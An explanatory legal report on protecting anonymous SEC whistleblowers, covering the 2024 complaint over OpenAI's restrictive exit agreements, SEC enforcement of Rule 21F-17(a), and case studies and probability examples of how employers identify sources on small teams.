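An employer rarely has proof of who sent an anonymous tip, and may punish someone on a guess. Courts applying other laws have held that this can still be illegal retaliation. In *Reich v. Hoy Shoe* (1994), the Eighth Circuit ruled that an employer breaks federal workplace safety law if it punishes an employee because it suspects them of complaining to the safety agency. The Department of Labor takes the same approach under Sarbanes-Oxley, asking whether the employer "knew or suspected" that the employee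 had reported.

If the company guesses correctly, Hanna has a good argument that Dodd-Frank should work the same way. She did report to the SEC, and the company acted because it thought she had.

A colleague whom the company wrongly blames is in a much worse position. Dodd-Frank protects a "whistleblower", which after *Digital Realty* means someone who has reported to the SEC. The colleague could point to *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), in which the Supreme Court let a police officer sue after the city demoted him in the mistaken belief that he was supporting a political candidate. But that case concerned a public employee's constitutional rights, and a court might well decide that the wording of Dodd-Frank rules out the same result. An innocent member of Hanna's team could therefore lose their job because she reported anonymously, and have no claim under the law that protects her.

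## The OpenAI complaint and letter of 2024

In June 2024, one or more current or former OpenAI employees complained to the SEC through a lawyer that the company's contracts discouraged staff from reporting to the government. The contracts had been in the news for a month by then.

### The exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI expected departing employees to promise never to criticise it. According to her report, as quoted in Willison (2024), the promise lasted for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely worth millions of dollars.

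Few outsiders had known about these terms, because the people who signed couldn't mention them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left in April. He wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* cites press estimates that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million, and a LessWrong post suggesting that more than 500 people may have signed.

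OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the day after the report. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he "did not know this was happening". According to AIWI, Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had known of the provisions and signed off on them.

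Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. Quartz quotes the exception, which covered agreements in which OpenAI had made the same promise in return.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on 4 June. Six of them signed anonymously. The letter was separate from the SEC complaint, though people sometimes confuse the two. It asked AI companies to make voluntary promises, and a different lawyer, Lawrence Lessig of Harvard, represented the group. AIWI follows both stories and doesn't link any signatory to the complaint.

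### A complaint in June and a letter in July

Stephen Kohn of the Washington law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto represented the clients before the SEC. The Washington Post (2024) dates the formal complaint to June, and Kohn's letter of 1 July already refers to it. AIWI gives July, probably because the press learned of the complaint that month.

The complaint is the filing under the whistleblower program, so the clients' claims to an award, confidentiality and protection against retaliation depend on it. Its text is not public. Kohn wrote in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that, in the complaint, the clients asked the SEC to investigate both the contracts and any misconduct that employees had been too intimidated to disclose. The complaint may therefore contain more serious allegations than the letter.

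Kohn wrote the seven-page letter as the clients' lawyer, to press the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to investigate quickly. It relied on contracts that the clients had already given the agency as exhibits to the complaint. An insider who sent only a letter like this would not have met the program's filing requirements.

Kohn never said how many clients he had. His statement refers to "one or more employees or former employees", so OpenAI couldn't tell whether to look for one person or several, or whether they still worked at the company. The Post spoke to someone it called "one of the whistleblowers", which suggests there were at least two.

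It's also not quite certain that the clients were anonymous to the SEC. KKC's press release, *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), calls the complaint anonymous. But Kohn's statement describes the client as a "Confidential AI Whistleblower", and the letter, as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, uses both words, which mean different things under the SEC's rules. The agency probably received no names, since a lawyer filed the complaint and the firm calls it anonymous.

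### How the SEC reads Rule 21F-17(a)

Kohn's case rests on Rule 21F-17(a), which bans impeding reports to the SEC. The eCFR text of the rule begins with "No person", so it applies to private companies like OpenAI as well as listed ones. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) confirms that the SEC has enforced it against both. The private companies include Monolith, an energy and technology business that settled in 2023.

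The SEC doesn't need to show that a contract silenced anybody. In its first case under the rule, against the engineering company KBR, the SEC (2015) knew of no employee KBR had stopped from reporting, but it acted because the wording might discourage people from reporting. This approach makes sense because an employee who reads a threatening contract and stays quiet leaves no evidence.

Daily Journal's *The SEC's recent enforcement actions confirm whistleblower protections* criticizes this approach, noting that in the cases after KBR the agency offered little evidence that the contracts had discouraged anyone. The companies also settled, so judges have rarely had to decide how far the rule reaches. A settlement shows how the SEC interprets the rule and what a company would pay to end the matter, but it would not bind OpenAI in court.

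### The four allegations

Kohn first alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. Telling the SEC that a company misled its investors is a form of criticism, so a ban on criticising an employer can cover it even without mentioning regulators. Read literally, OpenAI's exit agreement would have let the company take a former employee's equity for sending such a tip.

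To support this point, Kohn cited the SEC's 2022 case against the security company Brink's, whose employees faced damages of $75,000 if they gave confidential information to outsiders without permission. A closer match is the 2016 case against the data company NeuStar. Its severance agreements barred former staff from disparaging it to regulators, including the SEC, and those who did could lose nearly all their severance pay. The NeuStar case is also stronger than most because the SEC found that the clause had impeded at least one former employee.

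The second allegation was that OpenAI required employees to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. KBR had similarly made witnesses in some internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without its legal department's approval. BlueLinx, a building products distributor that Kohn also cited, restricted what departing employees could disclose to third parties, including the SEC.

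This is the most damaging of the four terms for someone who wants to stay anonymous, because it requires employees to tell the company that they are about to report it. An employee who files secretly through a lawyer breaks the contract and may fear a lawsuit if the company learns their name.

Kohn also objected to secrecy about the agreements. A ban on discussing an unlawful contract hides evidence of the violation and keeps employees from comparing terms or showing them to a regulator. The precedent, a case against J.P. Morgan, was six months old. According to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), the bank's securities business had regularly asked retail clients to sign confidential releases if they received a credit or settlement of more than $1,000. Orrick's *Bank to pay $18 million for violating a whistleblower protection rule*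 (2024) puts the number of clients at 362 or more. The releases allowed clients to answer the SEC's questions but not to contact the agency on their own initiative.

That case involved a regulated financial firm and its customers, so it isn't a perfect precedent for an AI company and its staff. But J.P. Morgan's clients, like the employees who signed OpenAI's exit papers, had to keep even the existence of their agreements secret.

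Finally, Kohn alleged that OpenAI made employees waive their right to whistleblower awards. He cited five earlier cases, including those against BlueLinx and the asset manager BlackRock. Such a waiver removes only the award and leaves people free to talk to the SEC. But it can still keep anonymous whistleblowers from reporting, because they need a lawyer and may think they can't pay one if they believe they have signed away the award.

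Outsiders can check only some of the complaint's allegations. Vox had already reported the non-disparagement and secrecy terms, and OpenAI acknowledged the non-disparagement terms when it dropped them. The public evidence for the consent requirement and the award waiver is Kohn's description of documents he gave to the SEC.

Kohn also told the Post that the agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade secret law if they reported violations to federal authorities. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects confidential reports to the government and requires employers to mention this protection in their confidentiality contracts. An employer can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act from an employee who never got this notice. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) lists the Act among the laws that,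 according to the firm's fact sheet, OpenAI may have broken.

### What Kohn asked the SEC to do

The letter made four main requests, according to the Post and the firm's press release:

- make OpenAI hand over every employment, severance and investor agreement that contains a nondisclosure clause
- make it tell all past and current employees about the violations, and about their right to report to the SEC confidentially and anonymously
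- fine it for each improper agreement
- direct it to repair the "chilling effect" of its past practices

The request that OpenAI notify employees had a precedent in KBR's agreement to contact people who had signed its confidentiality statement. The request to fine OpenAI for each agreement was more ambitious, because the company had used the contracts for years.

Kohn argued that the SEC had a particular duty to act because of President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which directed federal agencies to help reduce the risks of AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so this argument no longer works, but the case under Rule 21F-17(a) did not depend on it.

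### How the letter became public

The Post published its story on 13 July 2024. It had obtained the letter from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has worked on whistleblower law for decades. Grassley's office told the Associated Press that legally protected whistleblowers had provided the letter, according to ABC News. KKC called the letter "leaked", but posted it on its website with a press release.

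So the SEC was not the source. Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) reports that the agency's spokesperson would not say whether anyone had made a submission. But the SEC's duty of confidentiality doesn't bind a senator who receives a document directly from the whistleblowers. A copy sent to Congress may reach a newspaper, so it is safer to leave out anything that could identify the sender.

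OpenAI could learn from the published letter that a complaint existed, which contract terms it covered, which law firm had filed it, and that somebody had given the SEC copies of its agreements. The letter did not disclose the clients' names, number or jobs, the text of the complaint, or the exhibits. Disclosing the exhibits would have posed the greatest risk to the clients' anonymity, since a signed contract has a name on it, and even a blank one may show roughly when its owner joined or left.

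None of these news reports named a client. Neither does AIWI's case study, written two years later, though it identifies seven of the open letter's signers. Hundreds of people may have had the same contract, which would have made the clients harder to identify than an insider on a small team.

The client who spoke to the Post took an additional risk of being identified, because people who knew them well might recognise their opinions or turns of phrase. But the complaint had already reached the SEC, so the clients could not lose an award over the interview, as others have by speaking to a journalist first.

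### OpenAI's answer and Grassley's questions

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Post that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

This answered only part of the complaint. The changes in May dealt with non-disparagement, and Wong did not mention the consent requirement or the award waiver. A policy that allows reporting also does not necessarily excuse a contract that restricts it. The investment firm D. E. Shaw told its staff in 2017 that they could talk to regulators, but it took years to correct its agreements, and the SEC fined it. An employee deciding whether to report is likely to worry more about the contract they signed than about a general policy.

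Five senators wrote to Altman in July, asking OpenAI to confirm that it would remove any terms used to penalise employees who raised concerns. On 1 August Grassley (2024) sent a separate letter, after his staff had twice spoken to OpenAI's and asked for records. He wanted answers by 15 August to three questions:

- whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, with copies of the new agreements
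- how many employees since 2023 had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had let them
- how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023, and how each had ended

The question about requests was a good test of the consent allegation because, if OpenAI had refused employees' requests for permission, the SEC would have evidence of actual obstruction and not just a threatening clause. If nobody had asked, staff might have ignored the term or been frightened into silence by it.

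### What OpenAI changed later

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. The policy stated that the company did not prohibit anyone from reporting to the SEC or other agencies, or from giving them documents (OpenAI, 2024). The January 2026 version is more direct. It states that staff are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority" and don't need to notify the company in advance (OpenAI, 2026). It also names Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline.

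The 2026 wording is the opposite of the consent requirement that Kohn alleged. But neither version's main text mentions whistleblower awards, so an employee who signed a waiver can't tell from the policy whether OpenAI still considers the waiver valid.

Employees who report anonymously inside the company lost one protection between the 2024 and 2026 versions of the policy. The 2024 policy prohibited staff from trying to find out who had sent an anonymous report through the Integrity Line, OpenAI's internal hotline. In the main text of the 2026 policy, OpenAI replaces this ban with an assurance that it has no access to metadata that could identify the sender. That assurance helps only if the contents of the report don't identify the sender either.

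AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive among leading AI companies. But AIWI warns in its case study that the promise not to retaliate may be voluntary rather than legally binding. When OpenAI announced the revision, it repeated that its confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

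The importance of that exception became clear in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI explained in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) that the law protects California whistleblowers who tell the government or someone inside their company, but not those who tell private groups or the press. An OpenAI employee can therefore have strong protection for telling the SEC about a false statement to investors but none for telling a safety group the same thing.

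The researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. OpenAI reportedly fired them after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their chats with an outside researcher (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, calling the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asking OpenAI to promise not to fire people who share safety information. An insider who contacts a lawyer from a personal phone should ask that lawyer what to do if the employer asks to see the phone.

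### No public result, and what one might look like

No SEC action on the OpenAI complaint was public by December 2026. Kohn told the Post in July 2024 that the agency had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper couldn't determine whether an investigation had begun. AIWI's case study also found no public record of any action.

The SEC continued to enforce the rule, settling with seven companies over similar agreements in September 2024, two months after the Post's story. OpenAI is not among the seven listed by Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers. According to Debevoise, the agency reached no such settlements for 16 months after January 2025.

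The SEC brought its next such case on 22 May 2026, against the shoe retailer Foot Locker. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), about 148 departing employees had signed agreements between 2020 and 2024 to receive severance pay. The agreements let them file charges and take part in SEC investigations, but made them give up any award. Foot Locker had to pay $148,000, although the SEC knew of nobody who had stayed silent because of the agreements and the company had begun removing the clause before the agency contacted it.

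The order is encouraging for the OpenAI clients because it shows that the SEC, now under a chair appointed by Trump, still treats an award waiver as a violation even when the contract expressly allows reports. It also shows that a company that starts to correct its contracts before the agency contacts it, as OpenAI did in May 2024, can still face a penalty.

Less encouragingly, Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes the penalty as significantly lower than many earlier ones.

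| Company | Year | Who signed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR | 2015 | Witnesses in internal investigations | $130,000 |
| BlueLinx | 2016 | Departing employees | $265,000 |
| NeuStar | 2016 | Departing employees | $180,000 |
| Brink's | 2022 | Employees | $400,000 |
| Monolith | 2023 | Departing employees | $225,000 |
| D. E. Shaw | 2023 | New and departing employees | $10 million |
| J.P. Morgan Securities | 2024 | Retail clients | $18 million |
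| Seven companies | September 2024 | Mostly employees | $19,500 to about $1.4 million each |
| Foot Locker | 2026 | Departing employees | $148,000 |

Most of these penalties fall below the $1 million threshold for an award. Debevoise notes that Foot Locker's penalty was $1,000 per agreement and suggests that the SEC may use this as a benchmark. If OpenAI paid $1,000 for each of 500 exit agreements, the total would be $500,000 and the clients would receive nothing. At J.P. Morgan's rate of nearly $50,000 per client, the total would be about $25 million, and the clients could share up to $7.5 million. OpenAI would certainly argue that Foot Locker is the better comparison, and it probably is. The clients may have their best chance of an award if the SEC also counts the agreements people signed when they joined, or finds something more serious in the unpublished complaint.

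The SEC could still act. It generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. For a contract that OpenAI used in May 2024, that means until May 2029. The SEC may also have closed the matter already; it doesn't usually announce decisions not to bring a case.

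## Whether a lawyer can hide the reporter in a small team

A lawyer can file a tip without naming the client, but can't hide which employees knew the fact in it. The OpenAI clients were hard to identify partly because hundreds of people may have signed the same contracts. If only eight people know that a model failed a test, and the SEC starts asking about that test, the employer can narrow the suspects to those eight without seeing the tip or finding out which lawyer sent it.

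The reporter's anonymity set is the group of people whom someone looking for the source might suspect. Filing through a lawyer keeps the reporter's name out of the SEC's records but doesn't make that group any larger.

### What the employer sees

An employer normally never sees the tip. It tries to identify the source from the SEC's document requests, subpoenas, requests to interview certain employees, or questions to executives. If the SEC asks for a particular test report, the company can check who opened the file. If the SEC asks the chief executive about a remark made to two engineers over lunch, the company has two people to suspect.

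Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, describe the same problem for audits of AI developers. They write that whistleblower laws usually require a confidential channel for reports but give no formal guarantee about what an organisation may infer from what the auditor does next. The SEC's duty of confidentiality is broader in principle because it covers identifying details as well as the name, but the SEC can't investigate a fact without asking about it.

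Companies also have ordinary reasons to want the reporter's name. Steptoe's *Potential Risks from Identifying Whistleblowers* (2018), written by two lawyers at a firm that defends companies, explains that knowing the source can help an employer work out what the government has heard and how credible it is. The employer may also fear that the reporter still works there and is passing on its confidential response to the investigation. The lawyers warn clients that searching for the source can create new legal trouble, but call the wish to know "natural".

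### Eight people and one objector

Suppose Hanna, an engineer, is one of eight people who know about the failed test. Her company learns of the SEC's inquiry and assumes that one of the eight reported the test. With no other evidence, the company puts the chance that it was Hanna at one in eight, or 12.5%.

Then an SEC letter quotes a document that only four of the eight opened, including Hanna. The company rules out the other four, and the chance that Hanna is the reporter doubles to 25%.

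Hanna had also said openly in a meeting that the investor presentation was wrong. The company thinks someone who objected openly is five times as likely to report as someone who kept quiet. It therefore gives Hanna a weight of five and each of the three others a weight of one, which puts the chance that she is the reporter at five in eight, or 62.5%.

| What the employer has to go on | Calculation | Chance that it was Hanna |
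|---|---|---|
| Eight people knew | 1/8 | 12.5% |
| The SEC quoted a document that four of them opened | 1/4 | 25% |
| Hanna, one of the four, had objected openly | 5/(5 + 3) | 62.5% |
| Hanna had objected, but the SEC quoted nothing | 5/(5 + 7) | about 42% |
| The tip rested on a memo sent to 60 people, three of them objectors | 5/(15 + 57) | about 7% |

If *n* people are under suspicion, *k* of them objected, and the employer thinks an objector is *w* times as likely to report as someone who didn't object, the employer would put the probability that a given objector is the reporter at *w*/(*wk* + *n* − *k*). This doesn't depend on whether the SEC knows Hanna's name, so her probability is 62.5% whether she signed the tip, filed it through a lawyer or mailed it in an unmarked envelope.

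The figures depend heavily on a few assumptions, including the employer's guess that objectors are five times as likely to report. Hanna's 62.5% would fall to 40% if the employer thought objectors twice as likely to report, and rise to 77% if it thought them ten times as likely.

The company also assumes that somebody reported. If it thought there was an even chance that the SEC had started from a news story or a customer's complaint, Hanna's 62.5% would halve to about 31%. A quotation from an internal document also hurts her by making those explanations much harder to believe.

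The result also depends on whether the company trusts its access records, because a colleague who never opened the document might have heard it read out. If the company thought each of the four who never opened it was one-fifth as likely to be the source as a quiet colleague who had, it would put the chance that Hanna was the source at about 57%.

The 7% is the least reliable figure because it holds only while the employer believes the source had only the memo. If the SEC asks about the test itself in its next letter, the list shrinks back to eight people and Hanna's figure returns to about 42%.

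A low percentage isn't always safe either, because the employer can act without being sure. In the memo example, the three objectors together account for 21% of the suspicion, and a company that already finds them a nuisance might treat all three worse. People who object openly stand out even before a regulator contacts the company. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

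### Halliburton guesses from a signed email

Anthony Menendez, an accounting director at the energy services company Halliburton, sent the SEC a confidential complaint about the company's accounting on 5 November 2005. He had already raised the issue with colleagues in a memo that July. On 4 February 2006 he emailed the same complaint to the board from his work account, under his own name.

Four days later the SEC told Halliburton to preserve documents, but didn't say who had complained. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Halliburton Company v. Administrative Review Board* (2014), the general counsel had seen the email to the board and concluded that Menendez must be the SEC's source too. The general counsel told Menendez's boss and others that the agency had opened an inquiry into "the allegations of Mr. Menendez", and the boss forwarded the message to 15 people in his work group. His colleagues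 began to avoid him.

The Fifth Circuit upheld a $30,000 award to Menendez for retaliation. The SEC had properly kept his name from the company, but the company identified him by matching the subject of the inquiry to the one employee who had just made the same allegation in writing. A lawyer's name on the complaint would not have prevented this.

### HomeStreet questions the people who objected

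HomeStreet, a Seattle bank, searched for a whistleblower without knowing whether there was one. In October 2014 its treasurer told an employee to change an input so that an accounting test would produce the desired result. The employee and two colleagues refused and reported the matter to human resources and to an executive, who joined them in pressing senior management for an independent investigation. HomeStreet investigated and publicly disclosed the errors in November. By the time the SEC contacted the bank, management knew of four people who had objected.

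In April 2015 SEC staff sent a voluntary request for documents about the accounting, and the company assumed that somebody had tipped off the SEC. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of HomeStreet, Inc. and Darrell van Amen* (2017), a senior executive asked the only one of the three employees still at the bank whether he had gone to the SEC. When he said no, the executive asked whether he knew who had. At that employee's exit interview, another senior executive claimed to know who had "done this". That senior executive then called in the executive who had supported the three and asked him too, and he also said no.

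That executive left, and the SEC later asked him for information. He hired a lawyer, whose fees HomeStreet had agreed to advance. Before paying, the bank's counsel suggested that his contract might not cover a whistleblower and repeatedly asked for confirmation that he wasn't one. His lawyer refused to give it, and HomeStreet paid in full the next day. The bank had advanced legal costs for several other witnesses without asking whether they were whistleblowers.

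HomeStreet paid $500,000 to settle both the accounting charges and the charge of impeding whistleblowers, without admitting either. The head of the SEC's San Francisco office said in *Financial Company Charged With Improper Accounting and Impeding Whistleblowers* (2017) that companies "are severely missing the point" if they are more interested in finding a whistleblower than in finding out whether anyone broke the law.

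The SEC's order doesn't establish that any of the four, or anyone else, reported anything. The bank had published its errors five months earlier, which gave the SEC an obvious reason to write, but its executives still looked for a whistleblower and suspected almost only the objectors. If Hanna's employer reasoned like HomeStreet, a factor of five would be far too low.

The case raises the problem of how an anonymous whistleblower should respond when asked directly whether she is the source. If seven colleagues truthfully say no and Hanna declines to answer, her silence gives her away. If she lies, the company's lawyers can use the lie against her if she ever testifies. She and her lawyer need to agree on an answer before submitting the tip. The HomeStreet executive's lawyer objected that refusing to cover someone's legal costs because they talked to the SEC would almost certainly break Rule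 21F-17. Such an objection works best when made early and on principle, because a client who denies being the source and then stops denying it looks worse than one who never answered.

### The notebook in the Pipeline case

Peter Earle had been a trader at Milstream, an affiliate of Pipeline Trading Systems, which ran a private stock-trading venue. He went to the SEC after losing his job. On 25 April 2012 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that an SEC lawyer had shown an executive one of Earle's notebooks during questioning. According to Compliance Week, which reports both the newspaper's account and the SEC's reply, the executive knew the handwriting and later told colleagues, "Pete's the whistleblower".

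In a letter to the newspaper, George Canellos, the head of the SEC's New York office, denied that the agency had exposed anyone. *The SEC and Whitleblowers*, on the law blog The Race to the Bottom, reprints the letter. Canellos wrote that the staff had planned the use of the notebook in advance, that executives already knew Earle had approached the agency, and that several witnesses had volunteered that information. The SEC had also obtained the notes of all six or so traders and used other people's notes in the same session.

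The two accounts disagree mainly about what the executives already knew. If Canellos is right, the handwriting at most confirmed what Pipeline's managers believed. His argument about the six sets of notes is also reasonable, because when investigators have everybody's notebooks, knowing who wrote one doesn't show who cooperated. But the argument would fail if the executive knew that Earle had kept his own notebook and that the company had never handed it over.

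Pipeline is weak evidence about anonymous filing, since Earle had dealt with the SEC in person. It does show that anyone who has worked with a document's author can recognize who wrote it. A lawyer can deal with this danger with little effort by typing up a client's handwritten notes, telling the SEC that the originals exist, and explaining why staff shouldn't show them to anyone from the company.

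Compliance Week also mentions a clearer failure. In 2009 the SEC's inspector general found that an SEC lawyer had given JPMorgan Chase's counsel non-public information about a whistleblower, a compliance officer at the bank. The bank then used that information against the whistleblower in a lawsuit.

### A trader who stayed hidden

Grant Wilson traded currencies on a small desk at Bank of New York Mellon in Pittsburgh. For about two years he secretly helped lawyers and investigators who believed the bank was overcharging pension funds. Shattuck's *To BEQ authors re Citigroup mortgage fraud settlement* (2011), a page on a business ethics blog, reproduces the *Wall Street Journal* article that named Wilson in October 2011.

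Wilson's lawyers sued under false-claims laws, which let a private person, called a relator, bring a case on the government's behalf and share in the proceeds. They formed a Delaware partnership called FX Analytics to act as the plaintiff, so that his name wouldn't appear in the court papers. They first met him on a Saturday so that nobody would miss him at work. They also told him that if anyone asked, he should say he was a relator pursuing a false-claims case against the company. Saying this would have ended his secrecy, but it would also have proved that the bank knew about his role if it later retaliated.

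He never had to use the words because nobody confronted him, although the bank's lawyers looked for the whistleblower and his colleagues openly discussed who it might be.

The case is encouraging, though less so than "two years" suggests. The courts kept the lawsuits sealed until January 2011, when Virginia's attorney general took over one of them, giving the first public sign that an insider was helping. Wilson left in March, according to TribLIVE's *BNY Mellon's tipster lost $5M in bonuses*, so he spent only about two months on the desk after the bank could read that it had an informant. He had already left when a new complaint in August placed the source in the Pittsburgh currency trading department.

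He also had good cover. In October 2009, California had sued a rival bank, State Street, over the same practice, and by November BNY Mellon had received 42 queries from worried clients. So investigators could plausibly have asked about BNY Mellon's currency prices without a source on the desk. If an AI company's unpublished test result appears in an SEC letter, the company has no such alternative explanation.

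Leaving cost Wilson $5 million in deferred bonuses. McCulloch (2020) reports in *US banking whistleblower is awarded $50m* that in June 2020 the SEC paid a former BNY Mellon trader about $50 million. The agency wouldn't name the recipient, but New Haven Biz reports that a source told the *Journal* it was Wilson.

### Relying on documents that many people have

In the worked example, suspicion fell most when the tip was based on a memo that 60 people had received. A lawyer should therefore ask early how many people received each document and, where possible, base the tip on the most widely circulated ones.

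But widely circulated documents tend to reveal less. A memo sent to 60 people may report that "evaluation is continuing", while a file that four people opened records that the model failed. Only the file proves that the investor presentation was false. A tip based on the memo alone might never reach an investigator.

A lawyer can sometimes start with the memo. If it mentions the test and who was responsible for it, the SEC can ask the company for the results, and the company's response will include the file. This takes longer and relies on the company to hand over the right records, but the request the employer sees is then based on something 60 people knew.

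Citing several widely held documents can make the reporter easier to identify. Suppose the tip cites a memo sent to 60 people and a slide deck sent to 40, and only six people received both. An employer that assumes a single source will look at those six.

A long recipient list gives no protection if the copies differ. Elon Musk has said that Tesla once caught a leaker by sending staff emails that looked identical but had different numbers of spaces between sentences. If each gap has one or two spaces, six gaps allow 64 versions, enough to give each of 60 people a unique copy. A lawyer who describes such a document to the SEC, or retypes the relevant passage, avoids passing on the spacing, but a company could also vary the wording.

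### Paraphrasing

If the SEC never quotes the document in Hanna's case, the chance that she is the source falls from 62.5% to about 42%. Although that is a real improvement, she is still the most likely suspect by a wide margin. Paraphrasing hides which document the source had, but not that she was one of eight people who knew.

A lawyer can also hide the source's writing style, which matters if the tip reaches the employer. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of several researchers in closely related fields had written a short scientific text. The models' first guess was right 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers. An employer could use such models to compare a leaked tip with years of its staff's emails and reports.

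Rewriting a text helps hide who wrote it. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that identifies who wrote a news article, then uses its own reasoning to guide a rewrite. The rewritten articles were harder to attribute and kept their meaning. A lawyer who interviews the client and drafts the tip from scratch should achieve something similar, without giving a confidential draft to a chatbot.

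Deleting names and job titles is much less effective. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) found in *A False Sense of Privacy* that a commercial tool for removing personal details failed to protect 74% of the information in a set of medical questions. Stronger methods protected more but made the text considerably less useful. When the team is small, someone who reads that "a member of the evaluation team" saw the model fail on a certain afternoon can work out who it was without a name.

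Too much vagueness can ruin a tip. An investigator can't check "the model did badly in some safety tests", but can check "the model completed 37 of 50 attacks, and slide 12 lists none" in an afternoon. Counsel also has to certify the form, so replacing "37 of 50" with "most" is fine, but calling a failure a "concern" may not be.

The better compromise is usually to give the SEC the exact words and ask staff not to repeat them to the company. Counsel can flag the passage under question 11 of Form TCR, so that investigators know what to protect and ask the employer only a general question. But the client has to trust the staff's judgement, and in the Pipeline case the staff thought it safe to show a whistleblower's notebook to his former supervisor.

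### Choosing when to file

Waiting can increase the number of people who could have filed the tip. If the company plans to report the failed test to all 200 people in its research division, a tip filed a month after that report has far more possible authors than one filed the day before. If the tip follows a news story or a round of resignations, the employer also has other explanations to consider.

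But counsel controls only when the tip is filed, not when the SEC contacts the company. The SEC contacted Halliburton three months after Menendez filed and, by coincidence, four days after he sent the board a signed email. He would have been less exposed without that email, whatever day he filed. Hanna's lawyer can advise her not to start a written argument about the test while a tip is pending, though an internal complaint has legal advantages that may be worth the exposure.

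Waiting for an innocent explanation does not always protect the reporter. HomeStreet's executives went after the people who had objected even though the bank's errors had been public for five months.

Some people report only after they have left, as Earle did, or leave soon after the case becomes public, as Wilson did. The employer can no longer fire them, but it may withhold money it owes them, and other AI companies may hear about the report. People who leave also can no longer see what happens inside the company, which investigators may need to know in a long investigation.

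Delay has other drawbacks. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, a colleague may report the same facts first, and investors keep buying shares in reliance on a false statement. Waiting a few weeks for a report that is certain to circulate may still be justified, but waiting indefinitely for the team to grow rarely is, particularly if the company is about to sell shares.

### Asking the SEC to request records broadly

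The SEC can hide a source by asking for more than it needs. The lawyer might suggest that the SEC request every safety evaluation from the past two years rather than one report by date, and interview the whole team rather than the client alone. According to Canellos, the SEC did much the same at Milstream when it collected every trader's notes.

If the SEC asks about ten tests, each known to a different group of eight people with one open objector among them, the company has 80 suspects, and Hanna's chance falls to 5/120, or about 4%. This works only if the company can't tell which test matters. If only one result doesn't match what it told investors, its lawyers will find that result and go back to the original eight people.

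Broad requests also slow an investigation down because staff have to read what they receive and companies negotiate over the scope of large demands. The SEC doesn't have to accept a whistleblower's suggestions about how to investigate, but its duty not to reveal identifying information gives counsel a good basis for making them. The SEC is most likely to accept these suggestions if counsel submits them with the tip, along with a list of records that would make sense to request anyway.

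The SEC must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years, so a question about a risk disclosure may be routine. This gives staff at listed companies some cover, but not if the SEC's enforcement division sends a subpoena, which never looks routine.

Economists and computer scientists have studied a more radical version, in which the authority sometimes acts at random. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019) models an authority, a wrongdoer and a potential whistleblower whom the wrongdoer can threaten. If the authority responds too reliably to reports, the wrongdoer learns from each intervention that somebody talked and can base threats on it, so people stop reporting. If the authority sometimes intervenes without a report, or fails to intervene after one, the wrongdoer has a harder time telling whether anybody talked.

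Richter and Kusner calculate what this would require, using δ for the strength of the protection. If a company tries to infer from the auditor's choices whether a particular report exists, its rate of correct detections can exceed its rate of false alarms by at most δ, whatever method it uses. When δ is 0.1, watching the audits improves the company's chance of guessing correctly by at most five percentage points.

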